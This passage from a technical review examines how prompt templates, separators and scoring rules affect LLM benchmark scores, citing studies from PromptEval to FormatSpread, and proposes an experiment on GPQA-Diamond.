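1. It chooses which combinations to run. Each time, it picks one of the templates with the fewest results so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so that no template or question is neglected.
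2. It fits all the θ and β values to the observed marks at once. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. For each template, it adds the marks it has observed to the predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped, and divides by the number of questions.
4. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the quantiles. Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as what a user who knows little about prompting might get.

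Fitting a single model to all the results lets each result inform the estimates for other templates and questions. Suppose one template failed both questions it was tried on, while another passed two different questions. Their simple averages are 0% and 100%. If nearly every other template also failed the first two questions and passed the second two, the model attributes most of the difference to the questions and gives the two templates similar scores.

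An MMLU subject has about 250 questions. Spreading 200 evaluations evenly across 100 templates leaves two questions per template, so each template's average accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With the same 200 evaluations, PromptEval accurately estimated the median across templates when it also used information about the text of each template. It gave accurate estimates across the range of quantiles with about as many evaluations as two ordinary single-template runs, though the extreme quantiles, which matter most to people who want the best or worst case, were harder to estimate than the middle ones.

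The Rasch model has no interaction term, so it assumes that a better template improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. A template that helps on physics questions but hurts on law questions would violate this assumption. Polo and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge to the true distribution holds only if the model is correct.

Their full MMLU data, from 15 open models and 100 templates, suggest that such interactions are common. Most models had an average spread of around 10 points within single subjects. The spreads were relatively small when averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under every template. Averaging would not have reduced the spread if the templates had been generally good or bad across subjects. Gemma-7B-it was a partial exception, because the same templates tended to work well for it across many subjects.

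### Estimators since PromptEval

Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, leave the questions out of the model. They assume that each template has its own success rate, that these rates follow a mixture of Beta distributions, and that the observed counts are binomial draws. They then search for the distribution of rates that best explains the counts.

Suppose 100 templates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on three questions. About 3 of them will get none right, 19 will get one, 44 will get two and 34 will get all three. The raw scores range from 0% to 100%, but a single success rate is enough to explain them, so the fitted distribution of true accuracies would be narrow. If more templates than expected had scored 0% or 100%, the fitted distribution would be wider, indicating real differences between templates.

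On PromptEval's own data, the error of Tironi and colleagues' method was 46% lower on average than that of the Rasch version of PromptEval. With 300 evaluations on MMLU, its estimated distribution was off by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the Rasch version. The version of PromptEval that uses information about the templates' text was still more accurate on BIG-bench Hard, and on MMLU with larger budgets. Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the difficulty that questions share across templates, which PromptEval was designed to use.

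Both methods treat each model and subject separately. *N²* (2025) instead arranges the PromptEval data as a grid of 15 models by 57 subjects, with a distribution of 100 scores in each cell. It estimates a missing cell from the results for the most similar models or subjects. This could save money for a leaderboard that already has many results, but it doesn't help with the first model on a new benchmark.

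When an evaluator tunes the templates and reports the winner's score, that score is too high on average. PromptEval assumes a fixed pool of templates, whereas *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents SIREN, an estimator that starts from the shortlist produced by a tuning program. SIREN corrects the winner's score and margin of error to account for how the winner was selected.

Evaluators using any of these estimators must still decide where extra evaluations should go. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that repeated answers can shrink the error from decoding to zero but don't reduce the error from having a limited set of questions. In Messing's simulations on MMLU, using the budget to run each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following his variance formula. The formula favoured new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and then new templates. On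 a benchmark as small as GPQA-Diamond, evaluators run out of questions immediately, so templates are the next thing to add.

### An experiment to settle the question

For one model on GPQA-Diamond, an evaluator could settle how much the template matters without spending more than some evaluators already do. The 32 runs at the top of the usual range could be two runs each of 16 templates instead of 32 runs of one:

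1. Draw the 16 templates at random from a published pool. They should all ask for the same task and allow the same amount of reasoning.
2. Run each template twice on all 198 questions, with the same provider, engine, temperature and token limit. This produces 6,336 answers.
3. Save the full outputs and mark them twice, once with the benchmark's usual rule and once with a checked LLM judge.
4. Measure the decoding noise from the disagreements between the two runs of each template on each question.
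5. For each question, shuffle the results among the 16 templates at random, keeping each pair of runs together, and recompute the spread. Repeating this several thousand times shows what spreads would arise if no template were better than another in general.

If half of the variance comes from decoding and there is no interaction, the 16 averages would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from noise alone, and the expected spread between the highest and lowest would be about 5 points. A spread of 5 points would therefore be no evidence of a template effect, while a spread of 10 would be strong evidence. If the templates' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points, a test based on the variance of all 16 averages would detect the effect nearly nine times in ten.

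Comparing the two sets of marks would also test the claim that scoring rules create most of the variation. If the spread exceeds the shuffled spreads under the usual rule but not under the judge, the claim is right for this model and benchmark. If it exceeds them under both, the templates are changing the model's answers. If it exceeds them under neither, a single template is good enough to measure this model's average, even if many individual answers change.

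To test whether a shared template is fair, the evaluator runs a second model on the same templates and questions. The evaluator then computes the gap between the two models' scores under each template and checks whether the gaps vary more than decoding noise and the limited number of questions would explain. If they don't, any of the 16 templates should rank the two models correctly.

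## Why a change of format changes a model's answers

Some answers change with the template even after a careful judge removes marking errors, so these changes must come from the model. Answers changed in this way on nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions that students marked for Hua and colleagues.

A language model computes the probability of the next token from all the tokens before it. It processes the question and the punctuation around it in the same way, so a new separator or option label changes the values it uses to compute every later prediction. To produce probabilities, the model first gives each possible token a score called a logit. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

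Suppose that on the half-life question, under one template, C's logit is 0.3 higher than B's, which makes C about 1.35 times as probable. If a different separator raises B's logit by 0.5, B leads by 0.2 and the answer changes. On an easier question where C led by 3, the same shift would only reduce C from about 20 times as probable as B to about 12 times. Small shifts change the answer when the top options are close, which may be why templates changed far more answers on GPQA than on school science.

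### Biases towards particular answers

Some of these shifts follow a pattern. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3, mostly on labelling a text after seeing a few solved examples. On film reviews, reversing the order of two examples lowered a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, about as accurate as guessing. Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases.

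GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the examples, and the most recent labels even more. After three positive reviews and one negative, in that order, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words common in ordinary text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

To measure the combined bias of a prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with text that has no content:

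```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: N/A Sentiment:
```

An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A", and then picks the larger result. Here is how it would work for an invented, lukewarm review:

| | Positive | Negative |
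|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The answer flips from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold was 68%, which made the model right on 94% of reviews. The model had ranked the reviews almost correctly, but the original threshold was too low.

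This result supports both sides of the dispute about scoring. The bias is in the model's probabilities rather than the marking, so anyone who reads only the model's answers will get biased ones. But an evaluator with access to the probabilities can remove much of the bias without changing the model. On a news-classification task with four examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. The correction also made scores on film reviews more stable across 15 formats.

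The correction depends on finding text that has no content. For one-example prompts on film reviews, the word "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to only 69.1%, while a string of random letters raised it to 79.3%. In one task described in *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model has a good reason to lean towards yes, and subtracting that lean adds a bias. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the usual corrections also assume that every label is a single token, so they miss a separate bias related to label length.

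GPT-3 is an old model, and its exact biases are weak evidence about current models, but related biases persist in some newer ones. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the position of an option or document still has a pronounced effect in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, were almost unaffected.

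Models are also biased toward certain answers. A model asked to choose a random popular butterfly may answer "Monarch" however the question is put. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls this a deep bias. A shallow bias disappears when the question is asked differently. In Olmo-3-7B, most of the deep bias was already there after the initial training on text, but shallow bias grew at every later stage of the training that turned the model into an assistant.

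### The format inside the model

Sclar and colleagues tested whether they could identify a prompt's format from the internal state of LLaMA-2-7B. For each task, they ran 1,000 queries in ten formats and recorded the model's last hidden layer, a list of 4,096 numbers from which it computes its prediction, just before it produced its first token. They reduced each list to its 100 principal components, the directions in which the lists varied most, and trained a classifier to tell the ten formats apart. On queries it had not seen, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for random guessing.

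A model needs some record of the format to answer correctly, since it can't answer "II" without registering that the options have Roman numerals. So the 98% figure doesn't show that the format interferes with the answer. The results with only the top two components are more relevant, because the classifier tended to do better on tasks with larger spreads. The correlation was 0.42 with one solved example and 0.56 with five, which corresponds to about 18% and 31% of the variation in spread. Sclar and colleagues used strict matching for this comparison, so some of the spread may come from correct answers in the wrong form.

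Accuracy also varies irregularly with format. Along the chains of small edits in the same study, accuracy consistently rose or consistently fell across three formats in a row only about a third of the time. That is no more often than if the scores were in random order, since two of the six possible orders of three scores are consistently rising or falling. If each edit had a fixed effect regardless of the rest of the format, two edits to different features would change accuracy in the same direction about half the time.

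An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show which edit to try next. After an edit that raises accuracy, the next random edit will lower it about two times in three. A program that searches by making small improvements will soon stop at a format that scores better than similar formats but may be far from the best. A person who adjusts a prompt by hand one detail at a time has the same problem. FormatSpread avoids this problem because its search doesn't rely on similar formats having similar scores.

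Scores may vary less erratically across formats than the chains of edits suggest. Each score came from only 250 queries and most edits had small effects, so sampling error could also have put many of the scores in random order. Some features of the format also had effects of their own. In another test, with 500 formats per task, the separator after a field name clearly shifted scores on 43% of tasks, the numbering style on 45%, and capitalization on only 3%.

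### How far two prompts drift apart

Two papers from 2026 try to explain what happens between the input and the answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the hidden state at one layer of the model, which is **h₀** under one template and **h₁** under another. Let *y* be the token for the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

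**log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)**

The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't be larger than the two lengths multiplied together, so

**|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖**

If the gradient had length 0.05 and the hidden states were 20 apart, the log-probability could change by at most 1, which would multiply or divide the probability by about 2.7. It might not change at all, if the hidden state moved in a direction that doesn't affect this token.

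Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using the 12 templates from *ProSA*. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to compensate, so the limit on the change rose from layer to layer. An image classifier they trained for comparison did the opposite in most of its layers, drawing pictures of the same class together. They conclude that language models don't learn to treat equivalent prompts as the same, so the prompts can lead to different outputs.

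The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that a high limit allows a large change, not that it causes one. The limit also depends on a straight-line approximation that is reliable only over short distances. A distance of 70 may well be too far, in which case the limit could fail. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which keeps any two within 2 of each other. The language models' vectors can't have been scaled the same way if they were 70 apart, so some of the growth may only mean that the vectors got longer.

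Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they ran a question under one template, replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from another template, and let the remaining layers finish. Without the replacement, the log-probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed between templates by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it at the halfway point reduced the difference to 1.06, and at three-quarters to 0.73, a factor of 2. Every model and benchmark showed the same pattern. The differences therefore pass through these states, which is expected because the model computes its output from them. The experiment doesn't explain why the states diverge.

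It also measures only the probability of the next token, so it has the same weakness as first-token scoring. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which a letter naturally follows, while others stop after the last option, where a model might start a full sentence. That difference could account for part of the 2.49.

Within each family of models, a higher average limit correlated with a higher PSS, the *ProSA* measure of how often correctness changes between prompts, but each family had only two or three models. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. This can be consistent with Messing's finding that prompts caused 2.7% of the variance in accuracy, because a template that raises the logits of all four options equally doesn't change the model's answer.

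### Which words the answer depends on

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. They hide words from the question and options in every possible combination and record the score *v*, the log-odds of the correct answer, each time. For a pair of words, the interaction is whatever the two add together beyond what each adds alone:

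**I(lay, eggs) = v(lay, eggs) − v(lay) − v(eggs) + v(neither)**

If the four scores were 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the interaction would be 0.9. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. In one example, the model must choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The combination that should determine the answer therefore no longer supported the correct one.

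Their measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), compares each strong interaction under two templates, *I* and *I′*:

**IPS = average of |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)**

The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. Qin and colleagues computed it for 50 open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using five templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the answer changed between templates, about half of the strong interactions changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the interactions changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two.

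So a good deal can change inside the model while its answer stays the same, although the formula exaggerates how much. It counts any change of sign as 2, the maximum, even if the interaction only falls from 0.11 to −0.01. The method also explains less than its mathematics suggests. The interactions always add up exactly to the model's score, but that is true of any function of the visible words, so it isn't evidence that the model reasons with these groups. The finding that the strongest 3–5% of interactions nearly reproduce the score is better evidence, because it didn't have to be true.

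IPS was lower in instruction-tuned models, in larger models, and in models that use all their parameters for every token instead of routing each token to a few specialised parts. These are comparisons between existing models, which can differ in other ways. Solved examples also lowered IPS, and this evidence is stronger because Qin and colleagues tested the same models with and without the examples and changed nothing else. Tests on open-ended tasks led to the same conclusions about all four factors. The effect of instruction tuning seems to conflict with the growth of shallow bias in Olmo-3-7B, but the two studies measured different things. Shallow bias is a preference for one of many acceptable answers, while IPS measures how groups of words affect the score of a given answer.

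All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words, while those involving most of the words in a question remained unstable. Qin and colleagues propose this as the common mechanism, but their evidence is correlational, since they didn't stabilise any interactions directly to see whether the answers became steadier. Larger interactions may also be less stable partly because they combine more scores. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one between ten words combines 1,024, so small independent changes in the scores can add up to a much larger change in the interaction.

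### Instructions for the wrong task

Models that are too sensitive to format can also be too insensitive to the meaning of their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some of their templates described the task properly, some asked for a different task, and others inserted an irrelevant remark. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both when the template asked whether the model was "justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked whether the sentence was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the template included a remark about how annoying Middle English inflections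 were.

Most of the other models tested, including GPT-3 with 16 solved examples, also did about as well with at least some of the bad templates as with good ones. The answer words mattered more than the instructions. With one good template and 32 training examples, ALBERT, a small model, scored 22 points lower when the answer words were swapped, so that "no" meant that the sentence followed and "yes" meant that it didn't.

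Webson and Pavlick took this as evidence that models don't understand instructions as people do, but they had assumed without testing that people would do badly with the same prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving similar prompts to several hundred people. People also ignored irrelevant remarks, and with the one about Middle English they scored 79%, close to the models. But when the instructions were misleading, people usually did the task they were asked to do, while T0++ and another instruction-tuned model still tended to judge whether the sentence followed. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

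A stable score is not always a good sign. If a model gives the same answer when the instruction changes from "Does this follow?" to "Is this grammatical?", it may be responding to a familiar kind of question rather than to the instruction. A test of prompt sensitivity should include a few templates that set a different task, for which a competent model's answers should change.

### Telling an internal cause from a scoring effect

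The simplest way to check whether scoring causes some of the variation is to change only the scoring rule. In the FormatSpread study, 24% of single formatting edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points under strict matching, compared with 11% under log-likelihood scoring, so strict matching evidently added to the variation. But the remaining 11% doesn't precisely measure the variation that comes from the model, because log-likelihood scoring can also misjudge what a model would write.

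A better test is the experiment proposed above for GPQA-Diamond, which scores every answer with both the benchmark's usual rule and a checked judge. With 20 runs of each template, it would also work for single questions. If the model is right in 18 of 20 runs under one template and 6 of 20 under the other, the template has changed the model's chance of answering correctly. If it is right in about 10 of 20 under both, a difference between two single runs was probably luck. If the judge marks 18 answers correct under each template but the usual rule marks only 6 correct under one of them, the difference comes from the usual rule.

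Researchers with access to the weights could also replace hidden states, as Liu and Chu did, but judge the full answers that follow instead of the probability of one token. If replacing one template's state with another's also reproduces the other template's right and wrong answers, the difference in format is causing the change. As a control, they would need to shift the state by the same distance in a random direction. If that changes just as many answers, the model was nearly evenly split between answers to those questions, and almost any disturbance could have changed the results.

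## Whether larger and newer models are less sensitive

The largest recorded format effects come from models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, which few people would now choose for serious work. If sensitivity fades as models improve, evaluators may soon be able to go back to a single template. But newer models are often larger and have had more training on following instructions, many of them reason before answering, and evaluators give them harder and longer tasks. Comparing an old small model with a new large one can't show which of these changes caused any difference in sensitivity.

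### One character between solved examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates few-shot examples. They tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma, "#" and "?". The table gives the spread in accuracy, in points, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge).

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
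|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

All of these models are instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning alone doesn't remove the effect. The GPT-4o figure isn't comparable with the others, which were scored by log-likelihood. GPT-4o's API didn't supply the probabilities this needs, so the model wrote its answers and a text pattern extracted the letter. Most of its spread comes from two of the separators used between examples. It scored 33% with question marks and 49% with colons, and without those two the spread falls to 17.6 points. The text pattern may have missed some answers, but the question mark also gave the lowest score in 5 of the 12 tests on open models, so it does seem to lower performance.

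The small spreads on ARC-Challenge probably come from the scoring method. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 68.7% on it, close to what the similar Llama 3 70B scored in the OLMES study when the full text of each answer was scored, and far below what that model scored when it chose a letter. ARC-Challenge therefore seems to be the only one of the three benchmarks scored by full text, and changing the separator may affect the choice of a letter more than the choice of a full-text answer.

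Another result in the paper suggests that the original set-up was a poor test of some models. Su and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it with the same 30 separators. It averaged about 57% on MMLU with a spread of only 1.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40%. A 3-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have more knowledge than an 8-billion-parameter one from the same developer, so the larger model's scores probably understate its knowledge.

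The paper's abstract also claims that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. But in its full MMLU tables, Qwen or Gemma scores highest of the three smaller models with every separator, and Llama-3.1-8B never does.

### Size within one model family

The best test of size in that study is the comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, which come from the same family and generation. The 70B model had a smaller spread on two benchmarks and a larger one on the third. Su and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't eliminate prompt sensitivity, which is consistent with the FormatSpread results for LLaMA-2.

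Zhuo and colleagues' data in *ProSA* give mixed support to their claim that larger models are more robust. They averaged PSS, their measure of how often correctness changes between prompts, over four benchmarks and 12 prompts. Llama 3 70B was the most stable of the open models, followed by InternLM2-7B and Llama 3 8B, which are among the smallest. Three Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. Size helped more when the prompt contained solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, four Qwen1.5 models had similar PSS without examples, but the larger ones became less sensitive as the number of examples grew.

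On HumanEval's programming problems, GPT-4o solved 80% on average and had a PSS of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B solved 71% and had a PSS of 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B tended to fail the hard problems under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved a hard problem under some prompts and failed it under others. A better model can therefore be more sensitive on a given benchmark, because it can solve more of the hard problems, but not reliably.

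### Two frontier models on ten tasks

The best evidence that sensitivity has declined comes from *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025). In their main experiment, they tested eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied capitalization, separators, spacing and option labels, much as FormatSpread does, and put two solved examples in each prompt. They also tested two leading models of early 2025 on 10 of the tasks. The spreads below are averages over those 10 tasks, in points.

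| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Spread with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B but had about a sixth of its spread. GPT-4.1's average score was far from perfect, so its stability isn't just a result of having no room to vary. On individual tasks, the two frontier models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points.

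Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale, but the two frontier models were also trained differently and more recently. The scoring rule may also explain part of the gap. On the 52 tasks, the researchers scored the small models both by exact matching of written answers and by ranking the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 7 points under exact matching and 2 under ranking for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 16 and 1.5 for Gemma 2 9B. The small models' standard deviations on the 10 tasks, 5 to 6 points, are close to the exact-matching results. GPT-4.1 may therefore look steadier partly because it reliably writes its answer in the required form, as Qwen-2.5-72B did in Mehta's test of format compliance. Scoring with a judge could have separated this skill from the stability of the answers themselves.

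In majority voting, the evaluator asks the same question in several formats and takes the most common answer. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task and barely changed average accuracy. An earlier method, template ensembling, averages the probabilities across formats, so one bad format can distort the result. Suppose two formats give C a probability of 0.5 and B 0.4, while a third gives C 0.02 and B 0.95. Averaging selects B, by 0.58 to 0.34, but majority voting selects C, by two votes to one. Both methods require running the model once per format for each question.

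### Training models to ignore the format

Almost all of the instruction-tuned models that Qin and colleagues tested were less sensitive than their base versions. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which tuned models consistently lost accuracy when an instruction used a valid phrasing that was absent from their training. In another study it cites, the tuned model Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

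Light fine-tuning on varied formats has done little to reduce sensitivity to format. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on examples that repeated the same content in different formats, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose well above that of ordinary few-shot prompting, but the spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly for only one model and grew for another. Su and colleagues used random separators during fine-tuning and also saw no consistent benefit, though their model had little sensitivity left after ordinary fine-tuning.

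Batch Calibration, which doesn't change the model's weights, did better. It averages each option's log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average before choosing an answer. If a format makes the model lean towards "yes" on every question, the subtraction removes that bias. The method significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. It works less well when the correct answers are unbalanced. In a test where one label was correct 90% of the time, its performance relative to the other methods fell the most, because it treated a justified preference for that label as a bias.

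A simpler remedy is to tell the model what the format means. Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying which character separated the examples, and average accuracy rose for all three models on every benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points on MMLU. But in their full tables, the spread in accuracy across separators shrank in only five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 points to 46, because the line helped much more with some separators than with others.

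### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the prompt and its answer. This could reduce sensitivity, since the model can restate the question and check each option, making its final choice depend less on the prompt's original punctuation. It could also increase sensitivity on single questions, because a small change early on can send the reasoning down a different path. These differences could mostly cancel out in the average score.

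Indirect evidence suggests that prompt changes affect average scores less in reasoning models. Asking a model to think step by step does little if it already reasons, the position of an option hardly affected DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, and gpt-oss's scores varied no more across Epoch AI's prompts than across repeated runs. None of these results compares the same model with reasoning on and off across many equivalent templates, which would isolate the effect of reasoning.

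### Newer studies of different tasks

Some tests on specialised tasks show only small effects. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to Claude 3.7 and gpt-oss-120b, on 346 tasks from simulated cyberattacks. It scored their outputs from 0 to 1 against experts' annotations. Paraphrasing the prompts reportedly changed the scores by 0.032 on average. Changing the temperature shifted the average score for each stage of the attacks by at most 0.03.

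These differences are small in absolute terms, but some of the scores were also low. The models averaged about 0.25 at choosing the next step of an attack and at writing working exploits, so a change of 0.03 would be about an eighth of the score. The temperature results are also averages over all nine models, so gains for one model could offset losses for another.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports larger changes, but it is weak evidence about current models. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 samples from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Replacing medical terms with synonyms lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to about 96%, and restructuring the sentences lowered it to 93–95%. The paper defines this measure as a response rate but once calls it accuracy, so it is unclear how many diagnoses changed. Some replacements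 also changed the meaning, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the body).

*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a newer kind of model can still be sensitive to the prompt. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over many steps, often several tokens at a time. Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K and scored the answers it wrote.

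Accuracy varied across eight templates that differed only in single words or characters, by 1.1 points when the model filled in one token at a time and by 3.8 points when it filled in four at a time. The 1.1-point difference is about 14 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions and could easily be due to chance. Among templates that differed more in wording but kept the same meaning and answer format, one scored 78.5% and another 67.9%, a gap too large to be due to chance.

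The template also affected which decoding method looked best. Zhang and colleagues ranked seven methods under each of six GSM8K templates and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Tau averaged 0.54 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 0.50 for LLaDA-1.5. Someone who tested a faster method with one favourable template could conclude that it was just as accurate as the slow one, although most of the fast methods were less accurate on average.

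### What a high score can hide

When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score can't vary much between prompts. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests eight reasoning models on the American law-school entrance exam under three prompting conditions. One is a minimal prompt, and another casts the model as an expert instructor and prescribes a method of reasoning. If a model scored 100% under all three, it could still be sensitive to the prompts, and a harder exam might reveal a difference.

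Comparing error rates reveals some of the sensitivity that a small spread in accuracy can hide. Suppose an old model scores 60% with one template and 50% with another, while a new model scores 98% and 96%. The spread falls from 10 points to 2, but the worse template increases the old model's errors by a quarter, from 40 to 50 per hundred questions, and doubles the new model's, from 2 to 4.

Error rates exaggerate in the opposite direction, since one extra mistake doubles the error rate of a model that made only one. The odds of a correct answer, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, treat high and low accuracy symmetrically. The table shows all three measures for the invented models and for the MMLU results of Su and colleagues.

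| Model | Best | Worst | Spread | Errors multiplied by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (invented) | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| New model (invented) | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 points | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 points | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The larger Llama model is slightly less sensitive when measured by spread but slightly more sensitive when measured by odds, so these results give no reason to think that larger size reduced sensitivity.

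The right measure of sensitivity depends on the question. A company using a model cares about the number of failures, and 2 extra failures per hundred are better than 10. A researcher who wants to know whether models have become more robust should compare odds. Someone ranking the best models should compare the spread with the gaps between their scores, which also shrink near the top of a benchmark. A 2-point template effect matters as much when the leading models score 96% and 97% as a larger effect did when they were 10 points apart.

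When a benchmark is nearly saturated, there are too few errors to compare prompts reliably. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, scores of 98% and 96% under two templates correspond to about 4 and 8 errors. Even if only four answers changed and all favoured the same template, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Very low scores cause a similar problem, because a model that fails almost every task has little room to do worse.

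### Sensitivity in long tasks

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that prompt sensitivity has persisted but changed form. GPT-3 depended heavily on the wording and order of its examples. Later models need fewer carefully written examples, but their behaviour can still depend on the structure of the conversation, the requested output format, the available tools and how an agent is configured.

A plausible reason for this shift is that long tasks give the model much more to read besides the instruction. The template may be a large part of what the model reads in a multiple-choice test, but in a long task a 200-word instruction may precede 100,000 words of files, error messages and earlier reasoning. Replacing a word in the instruction with a synonym then matters less than whether the scaffold keeps the error message that explains the failure. The harness effects on ARC-AGI-3 came from this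 kind of scaffold choice.

Small effects can also accumulate over many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes about 61% of tasks. A scaffold that lowered the success rate per step to 98% would reduce that to about 36%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which makes the loss smaller.

*PentestEval* shows how large these differences can be. Yang and colleagues ran several systems three times on each of 12 simulated targets. PentestGPT, with its commands automated, succeeded in 31% of runs, while two fully autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 3% and 6%. The systems differ in more than their prompts, but the gap is far larger than the reported effect of paraphrasing. In another experiment, the researchers gave a pipeline's later stages better information by replacing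 its early outputs with experts' answers, and its success rate rose from 31% to 67%.

### Measuring the trend across generations

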